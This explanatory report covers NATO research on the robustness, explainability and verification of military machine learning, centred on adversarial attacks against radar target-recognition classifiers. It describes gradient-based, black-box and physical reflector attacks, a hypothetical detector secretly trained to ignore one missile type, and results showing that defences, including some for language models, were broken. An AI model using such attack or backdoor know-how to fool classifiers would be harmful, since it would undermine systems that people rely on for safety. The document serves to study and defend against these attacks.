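# NATO research on explainable, robust and verifiable military machine learning

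## Who does this research, and what is hard about machine learning in defence?

Machine learning is software that gets its behaviour from recorded examples instead of rules written by a programmer. Armed forces want it for recognising objects in sensor data, sorting reports and suggesting decisions. NATO countries study it together through the Science and Technology Organization (STO), the alliance's research body, and much of that work is about trust. Researchers study whether a person can learn why the software gave a particular output (explainability), whether it still performs as required when conditions change or someone attacks it (robustness), and whether engineers can check it before anyone relies on it (verification and validation).

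The broadest public guide comes from the office of NATO's Chief Scientist, the alliance's senior scientific adviser. Granak, Reding and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Review*, summarised the STO's work on AI from 2010 to 2021, activity by activity. The review is useful mainly as an overview, because most entries give a group's purpose and conclusions in a few paragraphs, with hardly any measurements. The office that wrote it is also responsible for promoting the results. The review appeared three months before ChatGPT, so its judgements about what AI can do apply to an earlier generation of systems.

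### How the STO works

Most of the researchers work for government laboratories, armed forces, universities and companies in their own countries rather than for NATO. The STO brings them together, about 5,000 in all. Standing committees, each for one field, choose and oversee the work. In the years the 2022 review covers, these were six panels and one group: Information Systems Technology (IST), Sensors and Electronics Technology (SET), Human Factors and Medicine (HFM), System Analysis and Studies (SAS), Systems Concepts and Integration (SCI), Applied Vehicle Technology (AVT), and the NATO Modelling and Simulation Group (NMSG). Each activity's code begins with its committee's initials, so IST-144 is a project of the information systems panel.

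That structure is now changing, though older reports keep their old codes. According to NATO STO's *2024 Highlights*, an eighth committee, for "technology and science incubation", was to begin work in 2025. Nordic Defence Sector's *New chief at NATO's research organisation STO* says the programme was still being restructured when a French general, Patrick Aufort, took over the office that manages it in July 2026. Tampere Universities' *NATO STO 2026 Challenges Universities to Rethink Their Role* says the new structure has nine committees, over 450 activities and new coordination groups meant to tie research to military needs. It is an AI-assisted blog post, so its numbers deserve some caution.

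NATO STO's *Collaborative Programme of Work 2024* (2024) describes how a project starts. Anyone in the network can propose an idea, but at least four nations must support it, and the committee must then endorse the written proposal unanimously. A proposal for a full project also goes to the Science and Technology Board, where senior national research officials have two weeks to object. If nobody objects, the project is approved and may run for up to three years. These rules mean that a subject a single country would rather keep to itself can be dropped early without anyone outside knowing.

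The main kinds of activity differ in length and in what they leave behind:

| Activity | Purpose | Usual length | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory team | Find out whether a larger study is worthwhile | About a year | Often a proposal for a task group |
| Research task group | Work on a specific research problem | Three years | Usually a technical report, sometimes a demonstration or field trial |
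| Symposium | Exchange of results among more than 100 people | 3–4 days | Published papers |
| Specialists' meeting | The same, on a narrower topic | 2–3 days | Proceedings |
| Workshop | Discussion among selected experts | 2–3 days | Proceedings |
| Lecture series | Teaching for junior and mid-level scientists | Two days | Educational notes |

One line of work shows how these fit together, and how research on search tools led to questions about trust. Between 2013 and 2016, a task group on intelligence from social media, SAS-IST-102, found that analysts lacked tools for unstructured data. An exploratory team followed up in 2015 by looking at how to search text, images and video jointly. Its successor, task group IST-144, built demonstrations of such tools between 2016 and 2020, running past the usual three-year limit. A specialists' meeting, IST-158, criticised the work during that period.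 According to Granak and colleagues, IST-144 had concluded by the end that trust in military machine learning would require proof of robustness and accountability, meaning that decision-makers must be able to document why a system recommended an action. Another task group, IST-169, examined how people can understand what the algorithms do.

Nations pay for nearly all of this research by letting their own scientists spend time on it. A task group therefore has no large common budget to buy a radar or record a new data set, and its experiments tend to be national ones that members contribute. The exception is the Centre for Maritime Research and Experimentation (CMRE) in La Spezia, Italy, the STO's own laboratory, which has research ships and undersea robots. Customers fund its work directly. CMRE's *Maritime Resource Enablers*, for instance, names Allied Command Transformation, the NATO command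 responsible for modernising the alliance's forces, as the funder of a project on sharing scientific data. CMRE can therefore run a sea trial from start to finish, while a task group must usually assemble one from what its members already have.

### What a classifier does, and why a good test score can mislead

Suppose an air force wants software that labels vehicles in synthetic aperture radar images. This type of radar flies along a path and combines the echoes it collects on the way into one detailed image, even through cloud and at night. In these images, unlike in photographs, a truck appears as a cluster of bright spots with a dark shadow behind it, and the spots move when the viewing angle changes.

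The software is a classifier, a function *f* that takes an image *x* and returns a score for each possible label, say "tank", "truck" or "missile launcher". The label with the highest score is the answer. Inside *f* are a great many adjustable numbers, the weights. Engineers collect training data, which are images *x*₁ … *x*ₙ with correct labels *y*₁ … *y*ₙ, and choose a loss, a measure of how wrong the scores are for one image. An algorithm then changes the weights step by step so as to reduce the average loss

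(1/*n*) Σ loss(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ).

The classifier learns to use whatever in the radar images helps to predict the label, because nobody specifies which features it should use. It may use a tank's turret, but if all the tanks stood on gravel when the images were taken, it may also use the gravel.

Engineers test whether a classifier has learned something general by running it on labelled images they held back from training. If it gets 950 of 1,000 right, the usual statistical margin is about 1.4 percentage points either way, so they can expect roughly 93.6% to 96.4% accuracy on further images. This holds only if those images come from the same source, in the same mix, as the test images. Let *P* be the distribution of images and labels behind the training and test data, and *Q* the one the classifier meets in use. The test estimates the error under *P*. When *Q* differs from *P*, which researchers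 call distribution shift, the test score does not guarantee accuracy in use. Testing on 100,000 more images from *P* would only make the estimate of the error under *P* more precise.

A change in the mix of objects is a less obvious shift than snow, a steeper viewing angle, a different radar or a truck with a crane on the back, but it can do as much damage. A hypothetical classifier might recognise 95% of missile launchers and wrongly flag 5% of everything else. In a test set that is half launchers, 95% of its flags would be correct. In a region with 20 launchers and 100,000 other objects, it would find 19 launchers and raise 5,000 false alarms, so an analyst who followed up a flag would have about one chance in 264 of finding a launcher. The classifier would still be just as good at telling vehicles apart. Granak and colleagues mention high false alarm rates on large defence data sets as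 a reason why the IST-144 tools needed more research.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that the classifier gets it wrong. In the textbook version, the attacker looks for a change *δ*, smaller than some limit *ε*, such that *f*(*x* + *δ*) gives the wrong label although a person would see no important difference. An attacker who knows the weights can calculate, for each pixel, which direction of change increases the loss, and then nudge every pixel that way. Against a real radar, the attacker seldom gets to edit pixels and has to change the scene on the ground, which is much harder. Average performance on a test set is poor evidence about what happens under attack, because an opponent, unlike snow, searches for inputs that the classifier gets wrong.

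### Explaining, hardening and verifying

Explainability, robustness and verifiability are separate problems, and solving one does not solve the others, though people often treat them as one under the heading of "trustworthy AI".

Explaining the vehicle classifier means giving a person some account of its output, often a map of the pixels that raised the score for "launcher". If the map highlights the treeline instead of the vehicle, the analyst has learned something important, but the classifier's accuracy has not changed.

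Engineers can harden a classifier, for example, by retraining it on images with snow, noise or deliberate alterations, or by adding a filter that rejects strange inputs. These measures may protect only against the changes the engineers thought of, so a classifier that resists small pixel changes can still fail when a crew throws a net over its vehicle.

Verification starts from a written requirement. For example, a classifier must find at least nine in ten launchers, with no more than a set number of false alarms per hundred square kilometres, for specified radars, viewing angles and kinds of terrain. These specified conditions are the operational domain. Engineers verify the classifier by showing that it meets the requirement, and validate it by showing that analysts using it can do what they need to do. If the requirement omits snow, the classifier can pass verification and still fail on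 snow-covered ground.

The STO's own assessments were gloomiest about verification. Specialists at a meeting on AI for military decisions, IST-160, concluded in 2018 that the amount and complexity of code had outgrown formal analysis, the mathematical checking of what a program can do. They wanted a human operator to be able to step in, but conceded that this slows reactions. Four years later Granak and colleagues wrote that "AI remains a heuristic process with no current means to verify the output." Taken literally, this is too strong, since an analyst can check a single label by sending a drone to look. The more serious problem was that engineers could not show in advance that the labels would be right across the whole operational domain. NATO's six principles for the responsible use of AI, adopted in 2021, presuppose some evidence of this kind.

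### Why defence makes it harder

Civilian developers struggle with all of this too, so what is special about the military case?

The first difficulty is getting enough data. A company that wants to recognise cars can gather millions of photographs, but an air force may have only a few dozen radar images of a rival's newest launcher, all from one angle, and the country that recorded them may not want to reveal that it could. Granak and colleagues describe some military data as sparse or sensitive, and report a shortage of annotated "ground truth", meaning records that establish what an object really was. They also listed how many labelled examples a given task requires as an open research question. Pooling data across the alliance should help, but the STO's 2025 annual highlights, quoted in the NATO Association of Canada's *Parallel Progress, Divergent Systems*, describe data sharing in the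 collaborative programme as "largely limited to individual Research Task Groups". Allies have agreed to build a common framework for sharing data and trained models, and NATO says each country will keep control of its own data.

Military machine learning also faces opponents who adapt. So do spam filters and fraud detectors, which civilian engineers have kept useful for decades. But a bank learns within days or weeks which payments were fraudulent and can retrain its system on thousands of such cases, whereas an army that misses a camouflaged launcher may never find out. Opponents can also plant false data for a classifier to learn from, a risk raised at the IST-160 meeting. Granak and colleagues list protection against manipulated input as a research problem for every phase, including training and testing.

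The third difficulty is that realistic tests are scarce. In peacetime a force can fly its radar over its own vehicles on its own ranges, but the data it collects will almost by definition have a different distribution from data in war. Combat provides the missing conditions, but the resulting data seldom have correct labels. The war in Ukraine has increased the military use of AI, though ICDS's *Europeanising NATO* (2026) finds that adoption is uneven across European NATO countries, so their field experience will be uneven too. Human checking is the usual civilian remedy for a doubtful classifier, but it also has limits in defence. Granak and colleagues note the temptation to automate the response when an attack leaves less time than a person needs to react.

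### What an outsider can read

Secrecy affects both this research and the evidence available about it. Granak and colleagues describe three levels of access. Anyone can download open-access papers from the STO's website. Most of the AI activities are classed as NATO Unclassified, but reports at this level are not public. They require a login, which the STO gives to its own staff and to people from allied and partner nations. For reports at NATO Restricted and above, the website shows only a catalogue entry, and readers must demonstrate a need to know.

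The classification level seems to be set early. VTUSP's *Navrhy novych aktivit NATO STO podzim 2024* (2024), a Czech list of proposed activities, already marks projects due to start in 2025 as NU (presumably NATO Unclassified). CMRE also divides its output by classification. It published its annual report for 2025 and says it gave members of the Science and Technology Board a printed document at a higher classification.

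Readers without a login can see only abstracts, symposium papers, and articles that group members publish in ordinary journals. An abstract is decent evidence that a group existed and reached a certain conclusion, but it rarely lets anyone judge that conclusion, because the size of the test set, the conditions and the comparison method are in the full report. A symposium paper usually has those details, but it presents its authors' views rather than the group's. Journal articles are the easiest to check and probably the least typical. Researchers who cannot publish results on secret images will use public ones, so the open literature leans towards a few old, well-known data sets. An impressive score in such an article may be a poor guide to performance on the sensor a force flies, and a failure on that sensor may never be published.

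Another difficulty is that the STO has no approved organisation-wide terminology for AI, and Granak and colleagues warn that usage varies between activities. Two groups can each report a "robust" classifier but have measured quite different things.

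## How do NATO researchers define and measure robustness?

The task group IST-169 set out to agree on a definition of "robust" and find ways to quantify it. Granak and colleagues trace the group back to IST-144, which concluded that trust requires proof of robustness and accountability.

*Robustness of Artificial Intelligence for Hybrid Warfare* (De Marchi, Sharp and colleagues, 2021) states the aims of IST-169 in almost the same sentences that Granak and colleagues use for the conclusions of IST-144, including a remark that the paperwork of accountability will grow towards "non-human" complexity. It is hard to tell which group wrote them first. The sentences describe what military systems ought to have, and neither text derives them from an experiment. The false alarms from IST-144's tools were a good reason to doubt the tools, but they hardly show that officers would trust them if they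 were proved robust.

De Marchi and colleagues won the prize for best paper at IST-190, a 2021 STO symposium on AI and big data in hybrid operations, which mix military force with means such as disinformation. They worry mainly about manipulation. They imagine a missile detector that its maker has trained not to report one type of missile, and they ask whether a customer could ever discover this in such a large and complex model. They also want sensor input to be hard for an opponent to predict, so that fake data cannot easily compromise the analysis.

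The researchers define accountability as a record, made at the time of a decision, that lets someone check later whether the decision was right given the information then available. They think current systems give "take it or leave it" output and would need major changes to produce such a record. Models that keep learning in service are the hardest case, presumably because the version that gave the advice may no longer exist when an inquiry starts.

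### From a definition to a requirement

De Marchi and colleagues build on the definition from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, which describes robustness as the ability of a system to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances. A European Defence Agency working group on trustworthy AI also refers to an ISO/IEC standard in its entry on robustness, so military researchers in NATO and the European Union at least start from similar wording.

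No system meets this definition if it is taken literally, since any camera fails when its lens is covered. The phrase "level of performance" is also a problem, because a classifier that gets 60% right in all weathers maintains its level, while one that drops from 98% to 85% in fog does not, though most users would prefer the second. To make the definition testable, someone has to choose a measure of performance, a minimum value *a* and a set of conditions *C*. The classifier is then robust over *C* if its performance is at least *a* under every condition in *C*, and most disagreements about whether a system is robust are about which conditions *C* should include.

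De Marchi and colleagues therefore break "any circumstances" down into separate conditions that a model may face, and ask who needs a metric at each stage of a system's life. A developer choosing between two designs needs only a ranking. The buyer of a commercial model needs a figure that holds for the whole operational domain and that the seller did not produce alone. An operator mainly needs a warning about the particular input, because neither a ranking nor an average over thousands of test images shows whether the image now on the screen is one of the failures.

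### Which inputs count?

To describe *C*, De Marchi and colleagues borrow four sets of inputs from the British defence scientist Rob Ashmore. For the radar classifier that labels vehicles, they might look like this:

| Set | Contents | Example for the radar classifier |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs | Anything the software can accept | Any grid of grey values of the right size, including pure noise |
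| Operational | What the system should expect in its intended use | Vehicles on the specified terrain, at the specified angles |
| Failure | What arrives when another part of the system breaks | An image smeared by a faulty motion sensor |
| Adversarial | What an opponent can cause the system to receive | A truck fitted with metal reflectors to look like a launcher |

Engineers cannot test every possible input. There are 256 to the power of 10,000 possible images of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 grey levels, a number with more than 24,000 digits, and nearly all of them are meaningless speckle. Engineers can sample the operational set and report an average if they know roughly how often each kind of scene occurs. They can produce the failure set by deliberately breaking components.

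For the adversarial set, the natural score is the worst result an opponent can cause, because once an arrangement of reflectors works, every truck will soon carry it. The sets overlap in practice, since camouflage nets are both an attack and an ordinary part of military scenes. All of the sets are also limited to conditions that somebody foresaw, which is why DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran a separate programme, SAIL-ON, on unforeseen novelty.

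### Noise in the data and gaps in the model

De Marchi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of uncertainty in a classifier. Aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible because the image does not contain the information needed to classify the object. If a truck and a launcher both appear as the same four bright spots, more training images of that quality will not help the classifier tell them apart, although a sharper radar might. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, for example when its training data included no vehicles on snow, and more data can reduce it.

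Engineers often estimate the two by training several copies of a model from different random starting points and comparing their scores. Suppose the label is either "launcher" or "truck", and a copy gives the launcher probability *p*. Its uncertainty in bits is the entropy

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

which is 1 for an even split and 0 for certainty. The entropy of the averaged probability is the total uncertainty. The average of the copies' own entropies is an estimate of the aleatoric part, and what remains, which comes from disagreement between the copies, is an estimate of the epistemic part.

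Two images can both have an average probability of one half, and so a total uncertainty of 1 bit, for different reasons. If every copy of the model answers 50%, all of the uncertainty is aleatoric, and the sensible response is to fly closer. If half the copies answer 99% and half answer 1%, each copy's own entropy is only about 0.08 bits, and the other 0.92 bits come from disagreement between copies. In that case the image is probably unlike the model's training data, and an analyst should look at it.

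This could give the operator a warning that an average score does not provide, but it is weak protection against deception. The copies were trained on the same data and can make the same mistakes, and an opponent can search for inputs to which they all confidently assign the same wrong label.

### Titration

De Marchi and colleagues describe a robustness test in which engineers add haze or blur to images in small steps until the classifier is no longer accurate.

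If *s* is the amount of haze and *A*(*s*) the accuracy at that amount, the result is the smallest *s* at which *A*(*s*) falls below the required value. A hypothetical drone camera might recognise 95% of vehicles in clear air, 93% at five kilometres' visibility, 90% at three and 71% at two. If the requirement is 90%, the camera meets it down to about three kilometres' visibility. This figure is useful because a commander can compare it with the weather forecast.

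Titration can also change the choice of model, because the classifier with the best score in clear air may be the first to fail as conditions worsen. However, titration varies only one condition at a time, and a camera that works in haze or blur alone may still fail in a mild mixture of both. Simulated haze also lacks some of the effects of real haze, so researchers need at least a few real flights to confirm the breaking point in kilometres.

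Geometrically, titration moves each image in one chosen direction and records how far it can go before the label changes, but an attacker can choose any direction.

### Distance to the nearest mistake

To measure robustness against an attacker, researchers limit how much the attacker may change the input. For images, they usually measure the size of a change by the largest change to any single pixel, written ‖*δ*‖∞. With a limit of *ε* = 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, the attacker may alter every pixel by up to 8 steps. A change within such a limit is called a norm-bounded perturbation. Accuracy under attack is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly for every permitted change.

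Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, defined two further measures that De Marchi and colleagues take up. Both start from pointwise robustness, *ρ*(*f*, *x*), which is the distance from an image *x* to the nearest altered image that gets a different label from the classifier *f*. Adversarial frequency is the probability that this distance is within the limit:

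*φ*(*f*, *ε*) = Pr[*ρ*(*f*, *x*) ≤ *ε*].

Adversarial severity is the average distance for the images that fail within the limit:

*μ*(*f*, *ε*) = E[*ρ*(*f*, *x*) | *ρ*(*f*, *x*) ≤ *ε*].

A smaller *μ* is worse, because it means that tinier changes are enough.

Two hypothetical classifiers are tested on the same 100 images. Classifier A's label flips at a distance of 7 for 40 images and at 10 for the other 60. Classifier B's label flips at a distance of 1 for 10 images and at 12 for the other 90. Each classifier labels 95 of the unaltered images correctly, and its five mistakes are among the images whose labels flip at the larger distance.

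| Measure | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without attack | 95% | 95% |
| Accuracy under attack, *ε* = 8 | 55% | 85% |
| Adversarial frequency, *ε* = 8 | 40% | 10% |
| Adversarial severity, *ε* = 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Adversarial frequency, *ε* = 4 | 0% | 10% |
| Average distance over all images | 8.8 | 10.9 |

B looks much better at a limit of 8, and Bastani and colleagues would agree, since they consider frequency to be usually the more important measure. At a limit of 4 the order reverses, because A never fails and B still fails on one image in ten. A procurement officer who chooses the limit, *ε*, is therefore also choosing which classifier ranks higher, perhaps without knowing it.

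Adversarial frequency measures only whether an attack changes the label, so an input counts as robust if its label is wrong but stays the same. For example, a classifier that labels every input a truck has an adversarial frequency of zero. Accuracy under attack and adversarial frequency therefore do not quite add up to 100%.

### A quotation that turns severity round

Severity is easy to misread, and the NATO paper appears to have done so. Bastani and colleagues write that when frequency is high and severity low, "most adversarial examples are about *ε* distance away from the original point". They use "low severity" in the everyday sense of mild failures. Mild failures require large changes to the input, so *μ* is high, as it is for classifier A. De Marchi and colleagues add words to the passage when they quote it, and these seem to reverse its meaning.

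The original wording makes this mistake easy. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) repeats that wording in its original sense, with *δ* in place of *ε*, just after stating that a smaller severity value means a less robust model. Anyone who reads "low severity" as "low *μ*" will think that classifier A fails under very small perturbations, when it is classifier B's few failures that occur that way.

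De Marchi and colleagues also drew on *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020), which probably explains why their definition of severity is a mixture. In that paper, Buzhinsky and colleagues describe severity as the expected distance to the nearest adversarial example over all inputs, with no limit *ε*. They like this version because nobody has to choose a limit. But the two versions can rank classifiers differently. In the table, A scores higher than B on severity within the limit (7 to 1) but lower on the average over all images (8.8 to 10.9). A requirement that specifies only "severity" would let a supplier use whichever version suits its product.

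It is better to publish the whole curve, which shows how many test images have had their classification flipped at or below each distance. Bastani and colleagues did this in 2016. Readers can get every number in the table except the accuracies from such a curve.

### Scores depend on who attacks

All of these formulas depend on finding the nearest adversarial example. Nobody can search every altered image for a large network, so engineers run a search procedure, called an attack, and record what it finds. If the attack misses an adversarial example, the classifier looks more robust than it is, so the measured adversarial frequency is a lower limit on the true one. Certified bounds, which rest on proof instead of search, are a separate line of work.

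How large the gap can be is clear from the experiments of Bastani and colleagues. They took a small network, LeNet, that recognises handwritten digits with 99.08% accuracy, and set *ε* at 20. A fast one-step attack found a single adversarial example among 10,000 test images. An older and slower search put the frequency at 1.32%. Their own search put it at 7.15%. They then retrained the network on adversarial examples, two rounds with each of the slower searches:

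| Version of LeNet | Frequency found by the older search | Frequency found by the new search |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.32% | 7.15% |
| Retrained on examples from the older search | 0.99% | 6.97% |
| Retrained on examples from the new search | 1.12% | 5.03% |

The network retrained on the older search's examples had a quarter fewer weaknesses when tested with that same search, but it had barely improved when tested with the new one. It had learned to resist one attack. Even the new search examined only part of the space around each image, so the true frequency of weaknesses may be higher than measured.

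A larger network for small colour photographs was far less robust. Its ordinary accuracy was 91.31%, but the new search could change the label on 61.5% of images, with an average change of under three steps out of 255. Retraining reduced that share only to 59.6%.

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, which De Marchi and colleagues cite, Croce and Hein (2020) tested other researchers' defences. They combined four attacks with fixed settings into a package called AutoAttack, which counts an image as broken if any of the four succeeds. They ran it on 49 classifiers from recent papers, and all but one were less accurate under attack than the original paper had reported. The gap exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 classifiers and 30 points for 8. One digit classifier had a reported accuracy of 64.25% under attack, which fell to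 zero under AutoAttack.

The corrections also changed the ranking of defences. One defence for colour photographs had a reported accuracy under attack of 66.9%, compared with 47.04% for a standard method from 2018. AutoAttack reduced the newer defence's accuracy to 26.93% and the older method's to 44.04%.

Researchers can make such errors honestly. Most attacks follow the gradient of the loss to find inputs that the model misclassifies. Some defences flatten the gradient without moving those inputs any further from the original, so the attack fails and the researcher records the defence as a success. Croce and Hein found that researchers could make these errors even when they tried to follow published guidelines for testing defences.

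Image classifiers have improved since. The best model that Croce and Hein tested on the common colour-photograph benchmark kept 59.5% accuracy at *ε* = 8, and Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74% in 2024, measured with AutoAttack, by then the usual test. But researchers still overrate defences. In October 2025 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, in *The Attacker Moves Second*, broke 12 recent defences for language models, most of them with success rates above 90%, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. A robustness score is still of very little use to a defence ministry without the name of the attack and an independent attempt to break the defence.

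### What the survey leaves open

De Marchi and colleagues survey robustness metrics developed by others and test no military system. Their paper ends with the question of which metric fits which model, which was reasonable in 2021. According to iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a summary of that year's ISO/IEC report on the robustness of neural networks, measuring robustness was an open research area and engineers commonly combined several approaches.

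A bigger problem is that the pixel-based measures would miss the survey's opening example, a detector trained to ignore one type of missile. The detector ignores that missile even in ordinary images, so if the test set doesn't include it, adversarial frequency can be zero and accuracy excellent, and the customer won't discover the flaw. Pixel distances are also awkward for radar. Engineers usually compress the huge range of echo strengths before they display or process an image, so the same *ε* represents very different physical changes depending on the compression method. Putting a reflector on a truck's roof is a much more likely attack than spreading a faint pattern over the whole scene, but it changes a few pixels so much that it falls outside any small limit.

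A single metric is unlikely to stand in for the others. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, 2023) summarises a study of more than 500 models on five measures, including accuracy on familiar data, robustness to distribution shift and robustness to attack. Gains on one measure were mostly independent of gains on the others, so a force that wants all of these properties has to test for each.

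IST-169 was still running when Granak and colleagues wrote in August 2022. In May 2023, several of its researchers presented a sequel at a military communications conference in Skopje. *Evaluation of Robustness Metrics for Defense of Machine Learning Systems* (DeMarchi, Rijken and colleagues, 2023) applied robustness metrics to demonstration scenarios with military relevance, which partly addresses the question the survey ended on. But the paper's abstract gives no measurements and says only that the metrics "might be used" to help detect and handle attacks. It lists methods for checking compliance and mechanisms for accountability as future work, so two years after the survey the group still lacked tools for one of the two properties it had set out to make provable.

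No final report from IST-169 appears to be public. One may exist behind the STO's login, but an outsider cannot tell whether the group ever settled which metric fits which model. Meanwhile, the civilian standards bodies ISO and IEC have drafted a standard, ISO/IEC 24029-3, on using statistical methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. A NATO buyer may write that standard into a contract before anything IST-169 produces.

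## Can an adversary fool automatic target recognition?

An adversary can easily fool automatic target recognition on a computer. Researchers who know everything about a radar classifier can cut its accuracy from 90% to zero by changing each pixel by about one grey level. But nobody has published a flight test in which a real vehicle fooled a radar classifier this way. Even without an adversary, snow made classifiers in a German study miss about half the aircraft they should have found. How much a NATO force should worry depends on what an opponent would have to know and build to repeat the computer result in the field.

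### From echo to label

A synthetic aperture radar sends out pulses as it flies and records the echoes. An echo that returns after a time *t* comes from a distance of *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light. As the radar passes an object, the distance between them shrinks and then grows, so the phase of the echo (its place in the wave cycle) changes in a pattern that depends on the object's position along the flight path. For each position, software adds up the echoes that match the expected pattern, and the sum becomes the brightness of one pixel.

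Satellite radar images can be very sharp. *Generalization in deep learning-based aircraft classification for SAR imagery* (Pulella, Sica and colleagues, 2024), a study led by the German Aerospace Center, used images with a resolution of 23 centimetres in one direction and 58 in the other.

Automatic target recognition usually takes two steps. A detector searches the scene for possible vehicles or aircraft and cuts out a small square around each one, and then a classifier labels the squares. Like most published studies, Pulella and colleagues tested only the second step, using squares with the aircraft already in the middle. A high score in such a test does not show whether the software would have found the aircraft itself.

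Radar images look little like photographs. The radar supplies its own illumination, so a corner between metal plates looks bright because it sends the pulse straight back, while a smooth surface looks black because it reflects the pulse away. Tall parts of an object appear shifted towards the radar. Each pixel contains many small reflectors whose echoes reinforce or cancel each other, which gives even a uniform field a grainy texture called speckle. A stationary aircraft can look very different on a satellite's northbound and southbound passes. Masarik, Kreucher and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-End ATR Leveraging Deep Learning*, note that reading such images has always taken a trained analyst, and that there are now too few analysts for the volume of data.

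Pixel limits are hard to compare for radar because converting echoes to grey levels can severely compress their range. Pulella and colleagues compressed a range of 50 decibels, a factor of 100,000 in echo power, into 256 grey levels. On that scale, an increase of 8 levels, a common limit in attack research, means about 43% more echo power. If grey levels were instead proportional to signal strength, 8 levels would be 3% of the maximum, which would be hardly visible on a bright spot but a very large relative change on dark ground.

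### Why tiny changes add up

The simplest classifier gives every pixel a weight and adds up the results. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness *x*ᵢ between 0 and 1, the score is

*s* = Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ + *b*,

where *b* is a constant. A positive score means "launcher" and a negative one means "truck". Suppose the weights have an average size of 0.01, some positive and some negative. An attacker who knows them darkens each pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens each pixel with a negative weight by 0.01. Every one of these changes pushes the score down, so the total shift is

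0.01 × Σ|*w*ᵢ| = 0.01 × 10,000 × 0.01 = 1.

In a standard logistic model, which turns scores into probabilities, changing each pixel by at most a hundredth of the brightness range can lower the estimated probability that an image shows a launcher from 62% to 38%.

Random noise of the same size does almost nothing. If each pixel moves up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the effects cancel, and with weights of equal size the typical shift is only 0.01 × 0.01 × √10,000 = 0.01. The attack is a hundred times more effective because all its changes shift the output in the same direction. This is why a classifier can pass every test with simulated sensor noise and still be fooled by the attack. The attack is weaker on smaller images, and with weights of the same size it could shift the output by only 0.04 on an image of 20 by 20 pixels.

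For small changes to its input, a deep network behaves roughly like a linear model, with the gradient of the loss in place of the weights. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes the image in one step, using the sign of this gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recalculating the gradient each time and bringing the image back within the permitted limit whenever a step exceeds it.

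The usual defence, adversarial training, goes a step beyond the retraining that Bastani and colleagues tried on LeNet. Engineers reduce the loss on the worst version of each image that the attack can find:

min over *θ* of E[ max over ‖*δ*‖∞ ≤ *ε* of loss(*f*_*θ*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) ],

where *θ* stands for the network's weights. The network meets a fresh set of attacked images in every round and has to rely on features that survive them. Training takes longer, and the network often has to be larger to reach the same accuracy.

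### What the attacker must know and touch

The calculation above is a white-box attack, meaning that the attacker knows the model's weights. An army would rarely have its opponent's weights, so a black-box attack, which doesn't require access to the inside of the model, is more realistic. Alhajjar (2022), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, an article for the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, a NATO-accredited centre in Germany, explains how such an attack can work. The attacker trains a substitute model and designs inputs that fool it, because inputs that fool one model often fool another. This works less well when the two models were trained on different data, and a military classifier trained on secret images is presumably quite unlike anything an outsider can build from public ones.

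The attacker must also get the change into the image. Editing pixels requires access to the radar's data link or to the computers behind it, and someone with that access could delete the image instead. Digital attacks are therefore mainly useful for measuring a classifier's worst-case performance, though they may also be a threat from insiders and suppliers.

A physical attack needs no access to the computers, because the attacker changes the scene that the radar observes. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, reviewed the research on such attacks against radar recognition and found only simulations. Most earlier studies also assumed that the attacker knows the radar's viewing angle and can point reflecting objects precisely at it. That assumption is generous because commercial companies alone operate dozens of radar satellites.

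Lemeire and colleagues dropped the assumption and simulated the radar's own processing in more detail. They still fooled a small, widely studied network in 69.1% of cases, but they had full knowledge of the model. If every satellite pass were an independent trial, an attacker would fool the network on three passes in a row about one time in three. The true figure could be higher, because the same objects stay on the ground and the passes are not really independent. It could also be much lower outside a simulator, where the ground is uneven and no one places objects to the centimetre.

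In research on photographs, an attack has to use changes that a person would not notice. People read radar images poorly, so a physical attack on radar hardly needs to be subtle, which makes the attacker's task easier in this respect.

### What the sensors panel has published

The STO's sensors panel covers radar recognition and held a specialists' meeting on it, SET-273. The panel's task group on the subject, SET-283, studied neural networks and generative methods, worked with end users and released its report in 2025. Users can tell researchers things that no benchmark measures, such as how many false alarms an analyst will tolerate before switching the software off.

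No adversarial test results from either activity appear to be public. The group may have run such tests without publishing them, since a nation has strong reason to keep secret the changes that defeat its classifier. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether an attack would fool the networks that SET-283 studied.

Another STO committee, the information systems panel, did cover attacks. Researchers from Johns Hopkins University presented a paper on adversarial machine learning at its 2021 symposium, IST-190, where De Marchi and colleagues won their prize. At least formally, then, the alliance discussed attacks and radar classifiers in separate committees.

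Measurements are available only from national researchers, such as those of the US Air Force. *Adversarial ML Radar Literature* (Majumder, 2024) summarises tests that Majumder and colleagues published in 2020. In one data set they added adversarial noise to finished radar images, and in another they added it to the recorded signal from which software forms the image. The second test is more realistic because the noise has to survive image formation. They then tried to counter the noise with adversarial training and more robust networks. Majumder attributes unreliable classifiers mainly to training data that lack the necessary angles, noise and backgrounds, and he accepts "no excuse" for that.

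### Attack and defence scores from 2025 and 2026

Nearly all recent experiments use MSTAR, a collection of radar images of military vehicles that DARPA and the US Air Force produced in the 1990s. In *SRAW-Attack* (2026), researchers randomly split images of MSTAR's ten vehicle types, using three quarters for training and one quarter for testing, and ran standard white-box attacks on eight old and new networks. PGD succeeded 73% of the time on average, ranging from 60% to 82% depending on the network. The one-step FGSM succeeded 70% of the time.

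*Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (Brignac, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests a new defence on MSTAR. A generative model takes a possibly attacked image and produces several pictures of the same vehicle from other angles. The classifier labels each picture, and the majority label becomes the final answer. The hope is that the vehicle stays recognisable from a new angle while the attacker's carefully aligned changes stop working.

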